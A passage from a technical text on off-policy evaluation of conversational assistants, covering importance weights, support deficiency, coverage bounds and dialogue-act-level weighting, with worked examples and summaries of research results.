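Support can be missing because the old assistant had zero probability of writing something the new one would write. Top-p sampling, greedy decoding, filters that block certain replies and tools that only the new assistant has can all cause this. Small exclusions compound over a reply. If truncation excluded tokens with 2% of the new model's probability at each position, the old assistant could have produced $0.98^{200}$, or 1.8%, of the new one's 200-token replies.

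Without truncation, a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so the support condition always holds formally, but this is little help if the probabilities are tiny. In the earlier calculation with normally distributed log-ratios, if $s=0.2$ and replies are 1,000 tokens long, a typical reply from the new model is about 500 million times more likely under that model than under the old one. Only about one in eight billion of the old model's replies has a weight that large, so no log of realistic size would contain one.

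For a team with 10,000 sessions, very unlikely replies are as big a problem as impossible ones. A larger log would eventually include the very unlikely replies, at least in theory, but never the impossible ones.

### What the average weight reveals

Sampling settings can also produce weights that look normal when support is missing, as in the earlier case of the assistant that always asked. Suppose the old assistant ran at temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.9, the new one uses the same model at temperature 1 without truncation, and, for simplicity, they differ only in the first token. The log then contains only questions. Those that open with "Which" have a weight of $0.50/0.735=0.68$, and those that open with "Where" have a weight of $0.30/0.265=1.13$.

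These weights vary little, and the ESS is 94% of the log. But the self-normalised estimate is 70%, the success rate of the questions, while the new assistant's true rate is $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.4=64\%$. The estimate leaves out the 20% of replies that list flights because the log contains none.

The average weight again reveals the problem, since it is 0.8. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that this is no coincidence. They define the *support divergence* $D$ as the probability that the target policy picks an action the logging policy never would, and show that

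$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\Big]+D=1$$

Each weight times the old propensity is the new propensity, so the average weight under the old policy is the new policy's total probability of giving replies that the old policy could also give. If that average is below 1, the difference is the new policy's probability of giving replies that the old policy could not.

This also gives a range for the true rate. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the ordinary estimator counts every unsupported action as an outcome of zero. When a failure is labelled 0, the missing lists count as failures and the estimate is 56%. If the team relabels a booking as 0 and a failure as $-1$, the missing lists count as successes and the estimate becomes 76%. Apart from sampling error, the true rate must lie between these two estimates, and the gap between them is exactly $D$.

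The team has to do this check before rescaling the weights, because self-normalised weights average 1 by construction. It also needs the propensities that actually applied. In this example, a team that forgot about the sampling settings would use the first column of the table for both assistants. Every weight would then be 1, so the average would also be 1 and the estimate would still be 70%.

The average weight can be noisy. Sachdeva and colleagues bound how far it is likely to be from its expected value, and the bound depends on the smallest propensity of any supported action. With 10,000 sessions and a smallest propensity of 0.2, the average is within 0.05 of its expected value with a probability of at least 73%. With a smallest propensity of 0.01, the bound is vacuous, and the propensities of whole replies are far smaller than that. In their experiments, the average weight and the support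 divergence added up to 1 as the data grew, but the researchers had set all propensities below 0.01 to zero.

For free text, then, an average weight near 1 is necessary but not sufficient. With the 1,000-token replies above, the average over 10,000 sessions would usually be around 0.01, a clear warning even though support formally holds. With 200-token replies, it would usually be only a little below 1, although the true ESS is 3. The team therefore needs to check both the average and the ESS on the original weights.

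### A test on real replies

Landesberg and Narayan tested utterance weighting on replies from real models. They took 5,000 opening messages from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models, and kept 4,961 after filtering. Five policies replied to each message. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt. The others were a clone with the same model and prompt but a different random seed, the same model with a modified system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately confusing and unhelpful policy.

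Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-5 score every reply and treated its scores as the true outcomes. A much cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, also scored every reply as a *judge*. Most of the estimators learned to predict GPT-5's score from the judge's score, using GPT-5's scores for a fraction of the replies, between 5% and 100%. Landesberg and Narayan call this calibration. They compared 13 estimators at five such fractions and five sample sizes, with 50 random seeds for each combination, or 16,250 runs in total.

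The simplest alternative to weighting had each policy write a fresh reply to every message, then averaged the calibrated judge scores. The doubly robust estimators used both fresh replies and weighted logged ones. The table gives averages over all settings. Random guessing would rank 50% of the pairs correctly and pick the best of the five policies 20% of the time.

| Method | Pairs of policies ranked correctly | Best policy found |
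|---|---|---|
| Logged replies, self-normalised weights | 38.3% | 8.7% |
| Logged replies, stabilised weights | 47.1% | 19.0% |
| Doubly robust, original weights | 78.3% | 46.3% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | 90.9% | 81.0% |
| Fresh replies, uncalibrated scores | 90.9% | 79.6% |
| Fresh replies, calibrated scores | 91.8% | 84.1% |
| Fresh replies, calibration includes reply length | 94.4% | 89.5% |

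Weighting logged replies did no better than guessing, and adding the weighted replies to the fresh ones didn't help. The best doubly robust estimator, which also accounted for reply length, ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, slightly fewer than the fresh replies alone. Landesberg and Narayan had expected it to do best, and conclude that the weighted part added noise.

With all the messages and GPT-5 scores for only 5% of the replies, the method using fresh replies ranked about 99% of pairs correctly, at about one fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score everything. Calibration mattered more for the scores themselves than for the ranking. The 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value without calibration, but they contained it about 95% of the time when the scores were calibrated and the intervals allowed for errors in the calibration.

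Calibration can fail for a policy whose replies are unlike those the calibration was fitted on, so Landesberg and Narayan compared predicted and actual GPT-5 scores for each policy. The clone, the modified prompt and the larger model passed this check. The unhelpful policy's predicted scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, but it still ranked last because its replies were much worse than the other policies' replies.

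Before turning to why the weights failed, it is worth looking at them one policy at a time. The last column is explained below.

| Target policy | ESS, original weights | ESS, stabilised weights | Target-typicality coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Modified prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

Testing the clone is equivalent to using the old model as its own target, so all its weights should have been 1 and its ESS 100%. The 26.2% must therefore come from errors in the propensities. If the errors in the log-weights were normally distributed, a standard deviation of about 1.16 would produce this ESS, and a typical weight would be off by a factor of about three. Independent errors of only about 0.08 per token would add up to that over 200 tokens. Landesberg and Narayan suspect tokenisation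 mismatches, rounding and a hosting service that didn't always return the same numbers for the same text.

With the same model and a modified prompt, the ESS was about 30 out of 4,961 replies. This may be the most discouraging row for a team with a log, because prompt changes are probably among the most common changes that teams want to evaluate.

### Why stabilised weights looked healthy

*Stabilising* the weights raised the ESS from below 1% to above 80%. The method replaces each reply's weight with a smooth prediction from the reply's judge score. It fits one curve that can only rise with the score and one that can only fall, then mixes them with a constant weight of 1, choosing the mixture that minimises the estimate's variance. It then caps the variance of the weights and rescales them to average 1.

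If a reply affects the outcome only through its judge score, the team can average the weights of all replies with the same score without introducing bias. But the team has to estimate those averages from the original weights, and an ESS of 30 provides very little data for this. A procedure that selects for low variance will then tend towards equal weights.

The ESS of the new weights is therefore no evidence that the two policies overlap. Setting every weight to 1 would give an ESS of 100% for any new model, even one whose replies never appear in the log. Landesberg and Narayan prove that fitting such a rising curve, in its exact form, never lowers the ESS, so an increase was to be expected whatever the data.

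Another of their results fits this explanation. Although the stabilised weights ranked policies at random, their typical error with the unhelpful policy left out was 0.025, about the same as the 0.026 for fresh replies. Nearly equal weights give every candidate roughly the old model's score. If the ordinary policies all have similar true scores, this is close to the right answer for each of them but useless for telling them apart. Length-normalised ratios, which also had an almost perfect ESS, failed in the same way.

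### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure differently, with a lower bound on the standard error. Take any set $\mathcal T$ of contexts and replies that are typical of the new model. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the new model's reply falls in the set and $\beta$ the probability that the old model's does. Then

$$\text{SE}\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma_{\mathcal T}}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt\beta}\cdot\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\mathcal T}}$$

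The first factor is roughly the standard error from $n$ live conversations, where $\sigma_{\mathcal T}$ is the smallest spread of outcomes for any reply in the set. The second is larger when the old model rarely writes replies of this kind. The third is larger when the two models distribute probability differently across replies within the set, as measured by the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2_{\mathcal T}$.

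Even if the team knew the expected outcome of every reply, the weights would still multiply the remaining randomness in outcomes. The variance is therefore at least $\sigma_{\mathcal T}^2$ times the average squared weight inside the set, and this average equals $(\alpha^2/\beta)(1+\chi^2_{\mathcal T})$.

To measure $\beta$, Landesberg and Narayan define *target-typicality coverage* (TTC). The new model writes replies to the same messages, and they compute each reply's average negative log-probability per token, which is high when the model gives the tokens low probabilities. The set $\mathcal T$ contains every reply below the 90th percentile of this average, so $\alpha=0.9$ by definition. TTC is the share of *logged* replies that fall in the set when the new model scores them. The three policies that differed from the logging policy had a TTC between 19% and 49%. Landesberg and Narayan advise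 against relying on logged replies when TTC is below 70%, a threshold they chose for detecting differences of about 0.02 with 5,000 replies.

The bound is correct, but low coverage explains less of the failure than they suggest. With a TTC of 19%, the second factor is $0.9/\sqrt{0.19}=2.1$, so poor coverage by itself would only about double the standard error. They report total inflation factors of 24 for the larger model, 38 for the unhelpful policy and 61 for the modified prompt. If these are the product of the second and third factors, the third must account for most of the inflation, about 12-fold for the larger model and 47-fold for the modified prompt. The modified prompt has the highest total inflation even though its coverage is the best of the three. Most of the inflation would then come from uneven weights among replies that are all typical of the new model.

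Under the 70% rule, a low TTC is a good reason to stop, but a high one doesn't show that the log is usable. TTC only measures whether logged replies are unsurprising under the new model, and the model might still not write such replies often. The test is also easier to pass when the new model is very unpredictable, because its own replies set a high threshold for surprise. The clone's TTC should have been 90%, like $\alpha$, but it was measured at 79.6%, which suggests that the errors in the propensities affect TTC as well.

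The bound also applies only to estimators that use the true ratios. Estimators that use stabilised weights can have a standard error below the bound, but only because they estimate a different quantity.

In a simulation, Landesberg and Narayan show that coverage can fall sharply even when the propensities are exact. For medium and large differences between the policies, TTC fell from above 80% with 25 tokens to below 1% with 400, and the error of the weighted estimate grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The error with fresh replies stayed near 0.01. But the simulated outcome depended only on the first token, so a ratio for that token alone would have been unbiased at any length. The simulation can therefore equally be read as an example of choosing too fine an action unit.

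The benchmark covers a single turn, so it doesn't test what happens when later user messages depend on earlier replies. All its messages come from one website, and the old model's probabilities came through an interface that failed the clone test. Landesberg and Narayan say they can't separate the effect of errors in these probabilities from the effect of poor overlap. A team that runs its own models and stores the original probabilities might do considerably better, at least for small changes.

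The true outcomes were also another model's scores, which favours fresh replies. GPT-5 can score any text, but nobody knows whether a user would have booked a flight after a reply she never saw. Fresh replies can therefore be a fallback only where there is a substitute for the user's reaction.

### Filling in replies that the log lacks

If the log lacks support, the team needs another source of information. Sachdeva and colleagues compare three approaches for training a policy from a log, all of which can be adapted to evaluation.

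One option is to remove the unsupported actions from the new policy and raise the probabilities of the others so that they add up to 1. In the sampling example, the new assistant would never list flights, and its success rate would be 70%. This estimate is unbiased for the restricted assistant, so it is useful only if the team is willing to deploy that assistant. Deploying it means running the old model alongside the new one to check every reply. The restriction may also remove the best actions. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect this is why it performed badly in their experiments on image classification and credit-card data.

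Another option is to keep the new policy and fill in outcomes for the unsupported actions. The cautious choice is to assume the worst possible outcome, which gives the 56% estimate for bookings. The alternative is to train a model to predict the outcomes, which the doubly robust estimator does automatically. The bias is then the share of unsupported actions times the average prediction error on them. If the prediction for lists is 10 percentage points too high and lists make up 20% of replies, the estimate is 2 points too high.

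This relies on the prediction model being accurate for replies unlike any it has seen, and we can't check this from the log. When Sachdeva and colleagues hid some of the input features from the model, the methods that relied on it performed much worse.

They also propose filling in the gap without a prediction model. They estimate the value of a policy that picks the rarest supported actions as often as possible, with weights capped at 100, and use this value for the unsupported actions. This assumes that actions the old policy never took turn out about as well as those it almost never took. That might hold for a flight-booking assistant that rarely listed flights, but there is no reason to expect it for a new feature such as a seat map.

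Sachdeva and colleagues prefer to consider only policies that give little probability to unsupported actions, which they enforce through the average weight. This approach needs no prediction model, so hiding features had no effect on it. A team comparing several candidate models could likewise drop any whose average weight is below 0.95. For the remaining models, unsupported replies can change the success rate by at most 5 percentage points. This helps with choosing among candidates, but if a team's only new model fails the test, the team learns only that it can't evaluate that model this way.

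The team can also collect the missing data. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, train policies by trying the unsupported actions on live users and taking everything else from the log. For evaluation, the team could show users the new assistant's reply only when the old assistant could not have written it. In the sampling example, 500 such sessions would measure the success rate of the lists with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Since lists are 20% of the new assistant's replies, this adds only 0.4 points to the uncertainty of the total. This method requires permission to test on live users, and it works best when only a few kinds of reply are missing from the log. If nearly all of the new assistant's replies are missing, it becomes an ordinary live test.

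*Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) deals with actions that the old policy never took in any context. This is harder than when an action is missing only in some contexts, because the log contains no outcomes for it. The paper addresses this by describing each action with several features. In its example, the actions are film thumbnails, and the features are the characters shown and the title's position and size. A new thumbnail may then be a new combination of features that all appear in the log.

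They start from the *pseudoinverse* estimator, which researchers first developed to evaluate combinations of recommended items. Instead of requiring support for every action, it requires two weaker conditions. The old policy must have used every value of every feature in each context, and the expected outcome must be a sum of separate contributions from the features.

The second condition can easily fail in a conversation, as it does in the earlier example with the loyalty number. There, the request lowers the outcome by 25 percentage points after a question but doesn't change it after a list. If the log contains no list with a request, adding the separate effects gives a prediction of $40-25=15\%$ for that combination instead of the correct 40%.

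Kishimoto and colleagues therefore allow some features to interact. But an interaction can be learned only if the log contains the relevant combination of features, which here is the list with a request. They combine this estimator with a doubly robust one for the actions that do appear in the log, and the balance between the two is adjustable. The method is for training policies, so it doesn't directly show how accurate an evaluation would be. Its features are also discrete and known in advance, whereas for a free-text reply somebody must first decide which properties of the text matter for the outcome.

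## Weighting by dialogue acts

The simplest assumption is that only a reply's dialogue act matters. The weight then compares how often the two assistants would ask, answer or refuse in a given context, regardless of phrasing.

A help-desk assistant for accounting software can answer a user's question straight away or ask a clarifying question first. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) trains question-answering assistants that face the same choice. Suppose the old assistant asks first 20% of the time and the new one would do so 60% of the time. Users solve their problem in 70% of the sessions where the assistant asks first and in 50% of those where it answers straight away.

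| Act | Old propensity | New propensity | Weight | Sessions in a log of 10,000 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Answers | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

The old assistant's success rate is 54%. The weighted average is $(1{,}400\times3+4{,}000\times0.5)/10{,}000=0.62$. This is the new assistant's success rate if users react to its questions and answers as they did to the old assistant's. The ESS is 5,000, or 50% of the log.

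In practice, a team has to estimate the two columns of propensities for both assistants. The probability of asking is the sum of the probabilities of every text that counts as a question, and it varies with context.

### From logged text to act-level weights

The team starts by defining a set of labels. Every reply needs exactly one label, so the team also needs rules for cases such as an answer that ends with a question. The weights depend heavily on the number of labels. With one label for everything, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the old assistant's 54%. If the labels are so specific that each text has its own, the act-level weight is the same as the utterance weight. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (2023) makes the same point about actions in general, noting that detailed descriptions give weights that come close to the original ones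 and have the same extreme variance.

A classifier or language model then labels each logged reply, using the reply and its context. The input shouldn't include the user's next message, because a label such as "helpful answer" could then depend on how the user reacted, which would mix the outcome into the action.

Next, the team needs the old assistant's probability $p_0(c\mid x)$ of each act $c$ in each context $x$. If a separate component chose the act and the log stored its probabilities, the team can use those. Otherwise, it can train a classifier on the labelled log to predict the act from the context, and use the predicted probabilities.

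For the new assistant, the team can generate data. It gives the new model each logged context, samples $K$ replies with the planned settings, labels them with the same labeller and counts how many have the same act as the logged reply. The weight of session $i$ is then

$$\hat W_i=\frac{\text{number of the } K \text{ sampled replies with act } c_i}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{\hat p_0(c_i\mid x_i)}$$

After the first turn, the logged context contains the old assistant's replies. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark that tests tool-calling assistants at fixed points in recorded conversations, warns that a model may pick up the style of the recorded replies and look better in later turns than it is. This imitation doesn't harm the weight, which depends on the new model's behaviour in exactly that context. But the counts don't show how often the new assistant would ask in its own conversations.

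None of these steps needs token probabilities, so a team can use act-level weights with hosted models that return only text. Utterance weights were ruled out for most of the providers that Landesberg and Narayan looked at because those providers' models return only text. The drawback of act-level weights is the amount of sampling. With $K=20$, a log of 10,000 contexts requires 200,000 new replies.

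### Why errors in the old propensities do more harm

The count in the numerator is noisy. If the new model uses an act with probability $p$, the share estimated from $K$ replies has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$. With $K=20$ and $p=0.05$, that is $\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/20}\approx0.05$, about as large as $p$. In 36% of such contexts, none of the 20 replies uses the act and the weight is zero.

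The errors in the estimated weights average out over sessions and leave the ordinary estimator unbiased, because the sampled replies don't depend on what the logged user did. Suppose the old assistant also used the act 5% of the time, so the correct weight is 1. The estimated weight is 0 in 36% of the contexts, 1 in 38%, 2 in 19% and higher in the rest, but it averages 1.

They add variance, but often not much. In the help-desk example, sampling 20 replies per context lowers the ESS from 5,000 to about 4,800. Even one reply per context would give an unbiased estimate, with an ESS of about 2,900. When the number of replies that can be sampled is limited, it is therefore better to sample a few in every context than many in some contexts.

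Errors in the denominator don't average out, because an underestimate raises the weight more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. Suppose the true probability of asking is 0.2 in every context, but the estimate is 0.1 in half of them and 0.3 in the other half. The weights for questions are then 6 and 2, which average 4 instead of 3. The overall estimate rises from 62% to 76%, and more data won't correct it. The average weight is 1.21, so the usual check would detect the problem, and self-normalisation would lower the estimate to about 63%. Both are less reliable when the errors differ between acts or between kinds of user.

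*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) measured how sensitive value estimates are to errors in the old policy's probabilities. In a simulated navigation task with 15 steps, average errors as small as 0.06 could change the estimated value by more than 50%. The effect is smaller for a single turn because the errors multiply over steps.

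They also tried several methods for predicting which of 25 combinations of drug doses doctors chose for patients with sepsis. A neural network gave overconfident probabilities. A simpler method, which finds the most similar patients and counts what their doctors did, came closer to the observed frequencies. That comparison is biased towards the simpler method, because the reference frequencies also came from similar patients. But the simpler method also gave better value estimates, with a mean squared error of 2.48 against 4.04 in one test and 2.04 against 4.65 in another. With a doubly robust estimator, the choice of prediction method made almost no difference, because the outcome model largely determined the result.

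A dialogue team could do the same by finding the most similar logged contexts and counting the acts in them. Whichever method it uses, the team should check the predicted probabilities on held-out sessions. For example, among turns where an act has a predicted probability of about 0.2, the old assistant should have used that act about 20% of the time.

Another option is to correct the weights after estimating them. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that calibration lowered the mean error from 2.99 to 0.71 on one control benchmark and from 0.176 to 0.110 on another. Its weights apply to state-action pairs, and neither benchmark involves dialogue.

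### When estimated propensities beat the true ones

Estimated propensities can still work better than the true ones, as Hanna and colleagues found. Propensities counted in the log itself correct for acts that happen to be too common in it, as in the flight-booking example. The errors of 0.1 in the help-desk example were unrelated to the log, so they did not provide this correction.

If the propensities don't depend on the context and $n_c$ of the $n$ sessions have act $c$, the estimated propensity is $n_c/n$ and the weighted average becomes

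$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{p_1(c_i)}{n_{c_i}/n}\,r_i=\sum_c p_1(c)\,\bar r_c$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the observed success rate after act $c$. The number of times each act happened to occur has dropped out, and only the success rates remain uncertain. In the help-desk example, the standard error falls from 0.0099 with the true propensities to 0.0065 with the counted ones.

*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows that counting in this way turns the ordinary estimator into a doubly robust one, with the observed success rates as the outcome model. In large logs, even estimating the propensities from details of the context that the old policy ignored helps, as long as those details affect the outcome. But every added detail leaves fewer sessions to count, which can increase the bias in small logs.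 The paper's bound on this bias grows exponentially with the number of steps.

This correction works only if the propensities are estimated from the same log. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, propensities estimated from a separate dataset did worse than the true ones in small samples and matched them only as the data grew. Adding a second dataset to the first also did worse than using the first alone.

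This also risks overfitting. A very flexible classifier could predict each logged act almost perfectly, which would push the estimated propensities towards 1 and make the weights too small. Hanna and colleagues suggest using separate validation data to decide how flexible the classifier should be, but this didn't always find the best one. In a simulated robotics task, a smaller network had about 25% less error than the network with the best validation score.

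### Errors in the labels

Label errors can be harder to notice. Suppose the labeller mislabels 10% of questions and 10% of answers for both assistants. It then labels 26% of the old assistant's replies and 58% of the new one's as questions, so the weights are 2.23 for questions and 0.57 for answers instead of 3 and 0.5.

The estimate falls from 62% to 58%. A 10% error rate has hidden almost half of the 8-point improvement, because it makes both the assistants and the success rates of the two acts seem more alike than they are. Both of the usual checks look fine, since the average weight is still 1 and the ESS rises from 5,000 to about 6,500.

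The labeller may also be better at recognising one assistant's questions than the other's. If it recognises all of the old assistant's questions but misses a fifth of the new one's, the estimate is about 60%, and the average weight is again 1. This difference could easily arise if people label the log and a language model labels the new replies, or if the team wrote the definitions while reading only the old assistant's replies. The team should use the same labeller for both assistants, hide which assistant wrote each reply, and check some of the labels for each assistant's replies by hand.

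### The act-level weight as an average

Act-level weights are closely related to utterance weights. Suppose the old help-desk assistant has two ways to ask its question, and the new assistant is much more likely to use the politer one.

| Reply | Old propensity | New propensity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which version do you use?" | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.4 |
| "Could you tell me your version?" | 0.05 | 0.54 | 10.8 |
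| Either question | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 |

Three quarters of the old assistant's questions use the first wording, so the average utterance weight among its questions is $0.75\times0.4+0.25\times10.8=3$. This is exactly the act-level weight. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, give the general identity. Within an act, the old assistant writes text $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)/p_0(c\mid x)$, so

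$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\mid x,c]=\sum_{a\in c}\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{p_0(c\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}=\frac{\sum_{a\in c}\pi_1(a\mid x)}{p_0(c\mid x)}=\frac{p_1(c\mid x)}{p_0(c\mid x)}=W$$

The old text propensities cancel, which leaves the new assistant's total probability for the act. The variance of the utterance weights then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(w)=\operatorname{Var}(W)+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(w\mid x,c)\big]$$

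The second part is the spread of utterance weights within each act. It can't be negative, so act-level weights never vary more than utterance weights. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) proves a similar inequality for sequences of actions, averaging over the situations in which a policy took them.

If the two assistants word their answers identically, the two wordings of the question alone reduce the ESS from 5,000 to about 1,650. With 200-token replies and a typical difference of 20% per token, as in the earlier calculation, the ESS would be below 2 for the utterance weights and still 5,000 for the act-level weights.

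The identity assumes that the old assistant could have written every text the new one might write. The act-level weight only requires that the old assistant had some chance of performing the same act, such as asking a question. If the old assistant never used the polite wording, averaging the utterance weights of its questions would miss the new assistant's polite questions, but sampling and counting would include them.

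Sampling is also more practical than computing act-level weights by averaging the utterance weights in the log, because a few huge weights would dominate the averages. The stabilised weights that Landesberg and Narayan tested had the same problem, although they used the judge's score instead of the act.

Saito and Joachims simulated 10,000 logged decisions in which the categories captured everything about an action that affected the outcome. With 10 possible actions, the mean squared error of ordinary weighting was 1.4 times that of weighting by category. With 5,000 actions, it was 12.4 times as high. With many actions, replacing the estimated category weights with the true ones reduced the error further.

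Less variable weights don't always mean a less variable estimate. Saito and Joachims prove that the estimate's variance can't increase if the category captures the whole effect of the action. They remark that this also holds when the category misses part of the effect, but a small example shows that it doesn't. Suppose the old assistant uses two wordings of a question equally often, and users always rate one of them 1/3 and the other 1. The new assistant uses the poorly rated wording 75% of the time, so the utterance weights are 1.5 and 0.5. Weight times rating is then 0.5 in every session, so the estimate has no variance. The act-level weight is always 1, so the weighted ratings still vary between 1/3 and 1. This case is unusual, but it shows that the guarantee depends on wording having no effect.

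### When only the choice of act changes

Some dialogue systems have a controller that picks the act and a generator that writes the text. If $g(a\mid x,c)$ is the probability that the generator writes text $a$ for act $c$, and the team replaces only the controller, the utterance weight is

$$w=\frac{p_1(c\mid x)\,g(a\mid x,c)}{p_0(c\mid x)\,g(a\mid x,c)}=\frac{p_1(c\mid x)}{p_0(c\mid x)}=W$$

The text probabilities cancel. In the help-desk example, the new assistant would still use the first wording for three quarters of its questions, so both wordings would have a weight of 3. Averaging equal weights doesn't change them, so the estimate is unbiased however strongly users react to wording.

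Weighting by dialogue acts works only if the generator keeps the same model, instructions and sampling settings. The log should also store the act that the controller chose, and the team should weight by that act rather than by a label inferred from the text. The generator may not always produce the chosen act, so an inferred label could differ from the controller's choice.

Many older spoken-dialogue systems had this structure. *Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for dialogue systems with large action spaces* (Weisz, 2017) describes one for finding restaurants. Separate modules recognise the user's speech, work out its meaning, choose a dialogue act, turn the act into a sentence and speak it. The dialogue manager, which chooses the act, can request a detail such as the area, ask the user to confirm it, offer a choice of values, give information about a restaurant, prompt for more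 input or end the call.

The full list has 1,035 actions. Of these, 1,024 give information, because there are four ways to choose the restaurant and 256 combinations of details to mention. To make training easier, designers also used a shorter list of 15 actions that leaves out the details, which hand-written rules then filled in. If two managers both choose from the shorter list and share these rules and a text generator, ratios over the 15 actions are exact.

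Weisz, Budzianowski and colleagues (2018) used ratios of act probabilities to train a dialogue manager that chooses dialogue acts on stored conversations. To limit the variance, they applied one ratio to each decision in the policy update instead of multiplying the ratios over the whole conversation.

These managers can still lack support because their designers added an *execution mask*, which gives zero probability to unsuitable acts, such as giving information before the user has said what she wants. If a new manager has a looser mask, the log contains no examples of the acts that the old mask blocked.

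*DialogXpert* (2025) chooses from a fixed set of acts. A language model proposes acts, and a neural network estimates the value of each and selects the one with the highest value. A controller that always takes the top choice is deterministic, so its log lacks support for any controller that would choose differently, because it has no examples of those other choices. A team that wants to reuse its logs should let the controller sometimes pick other acts and record the probability of each choice.

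### A health coach with real users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* used act-level weights in a pilot of a coach that analyses data from wearable devices. Seven students had 23 sessions with the coach, totalling 350 turns, and rated 280 of its replies from one to five stars. Each action combined a tool (none, web search, code or email) with a style (concise or detailed), giving eight possible actions. The weight for a turn was the ratio for the tool times the ratio for the style, clipped at 50. The plan was to keep the text generator frozen.

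The average error of 0.157 in the reconstructed tool propensities has a large effect on the weight of an unlikely tool. If the true propensity is 0.2, an estimate of 0.043 makes the weight 4.7 times its correct value, and an estimate of 0.357 makes it 44% too small.

The study compared four policies. The objective score combines tool-call success with a small engagement signal. The combined score adds satisfaction, with weights that depend on the user's health literacy.

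| Policy | Objective score | Satisfaction (standardised) | Combined score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool has the highest combined score, but its interval is very wide and overlaps the other three. It also has the lowest objective score and nearly the lowest satisfaction, while never using a tool does best on both. According to the study, the columns use different scales and estimators and so don't add up. Still, a ranking that changes this much depends heavily on how the combined score weights its parts, and I wouldn't use it to choose a policy.

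The differences between groups of users are even less certain. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.436 compared with never using one. For those with high literacy and low confidence, it raised satisfaction by 0.525. But the study divided seven users into four groups, so at least one group had only one person.

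The low clipping rate shows that extreme weights were rare, but not that there was enough data. For the policy that always uses a tool, every turn without a tool has a weight of zero, and the study doesn't list an effective sample size among its diagnostics. The study also weights each turn separately, so its estimates describe a change to one decision at a time in conversations that the old coach conducted. It doesn't claim unbiased values for whole conversations.

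The text probabilities also may not cancel here. They cancel only if the coach writes the same kind of reply when a rule makes it search the web as it did when the old system led it to search. If the rule forces a search on a question that didn't need one, the reply might be rather different.

### When the language model itself changes

Most teams with a new assistant have changed the language model or its prompt, and the text probabilities then no longer cancel. With $g_0$ and $g_1$ for the two assistants' wording, the utterance weight is

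$$w=\frac{p_1(c\mid x)}{p_0(c\mid x)}\cdot\frac{g_1(a\mid x,c)}{g_0(a\mid x,c)}$$

For the polite question, this is $3\times3.6=10.8$. Act-level weighting keeps the 3 and drops the 3.6, so it estimates the success rate of a mixed assistant that chooses acts like the new assistant but words them like the old one. In the help-desk example, the mixed assistant asks 60% of the time but still uses the blunter wording for most of its questions.

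Even a one-line change to the prompt can have this effect, since an instruction to ask before answering may change how the assistant words its questions as well as how many it asks. The act-level estimate equals the new assistant's success rate only if the change in wording does not affect the average outcome within each act.

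## Measuring the bias from ignoring wording

Act-level weighting relies on an assumption that Saito and Joachims call *no direct effect*. Given the context and the dialogue act, the exact text must not change the expected outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,c,a]=\mathbb{E}[r\mid x,c]\quad\text{for every text } a \text{ in act } c$$

Social scientists who study reactions to texts need almost the same condition, which they call *sufficiency*. In an example from *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), people read a candidate's biography and rate the candidate. If military service is the only feature the researcher records, sufficiency requires all biographies that mention it to get the same average rating, although individual readers' ratings may differ. The condition fails if one biography adds that the candidate was dishonourably discharged.

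The estimate of 62% for the new help-desk assistant assumed that its questions would lead to a solution in 70% of sessions, as the old assistant's did. If they do so in only 60%, the new assistant's true success rate is $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.5=56\%$. The old assistant's rate was 54%, so the team reports a gain of 8 percentage points when the real gain is 2. The usual checks don't reveal the error, because the average weight is still 1 and the ESS is still 5,000.

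### The size of the bias

Let $m_0(x,c)$ be the average outcome when the old assistant words act $c$ in context $x$, and $m_1(x,c)$ the average when the new one does. The expected value of the act-level estimate is

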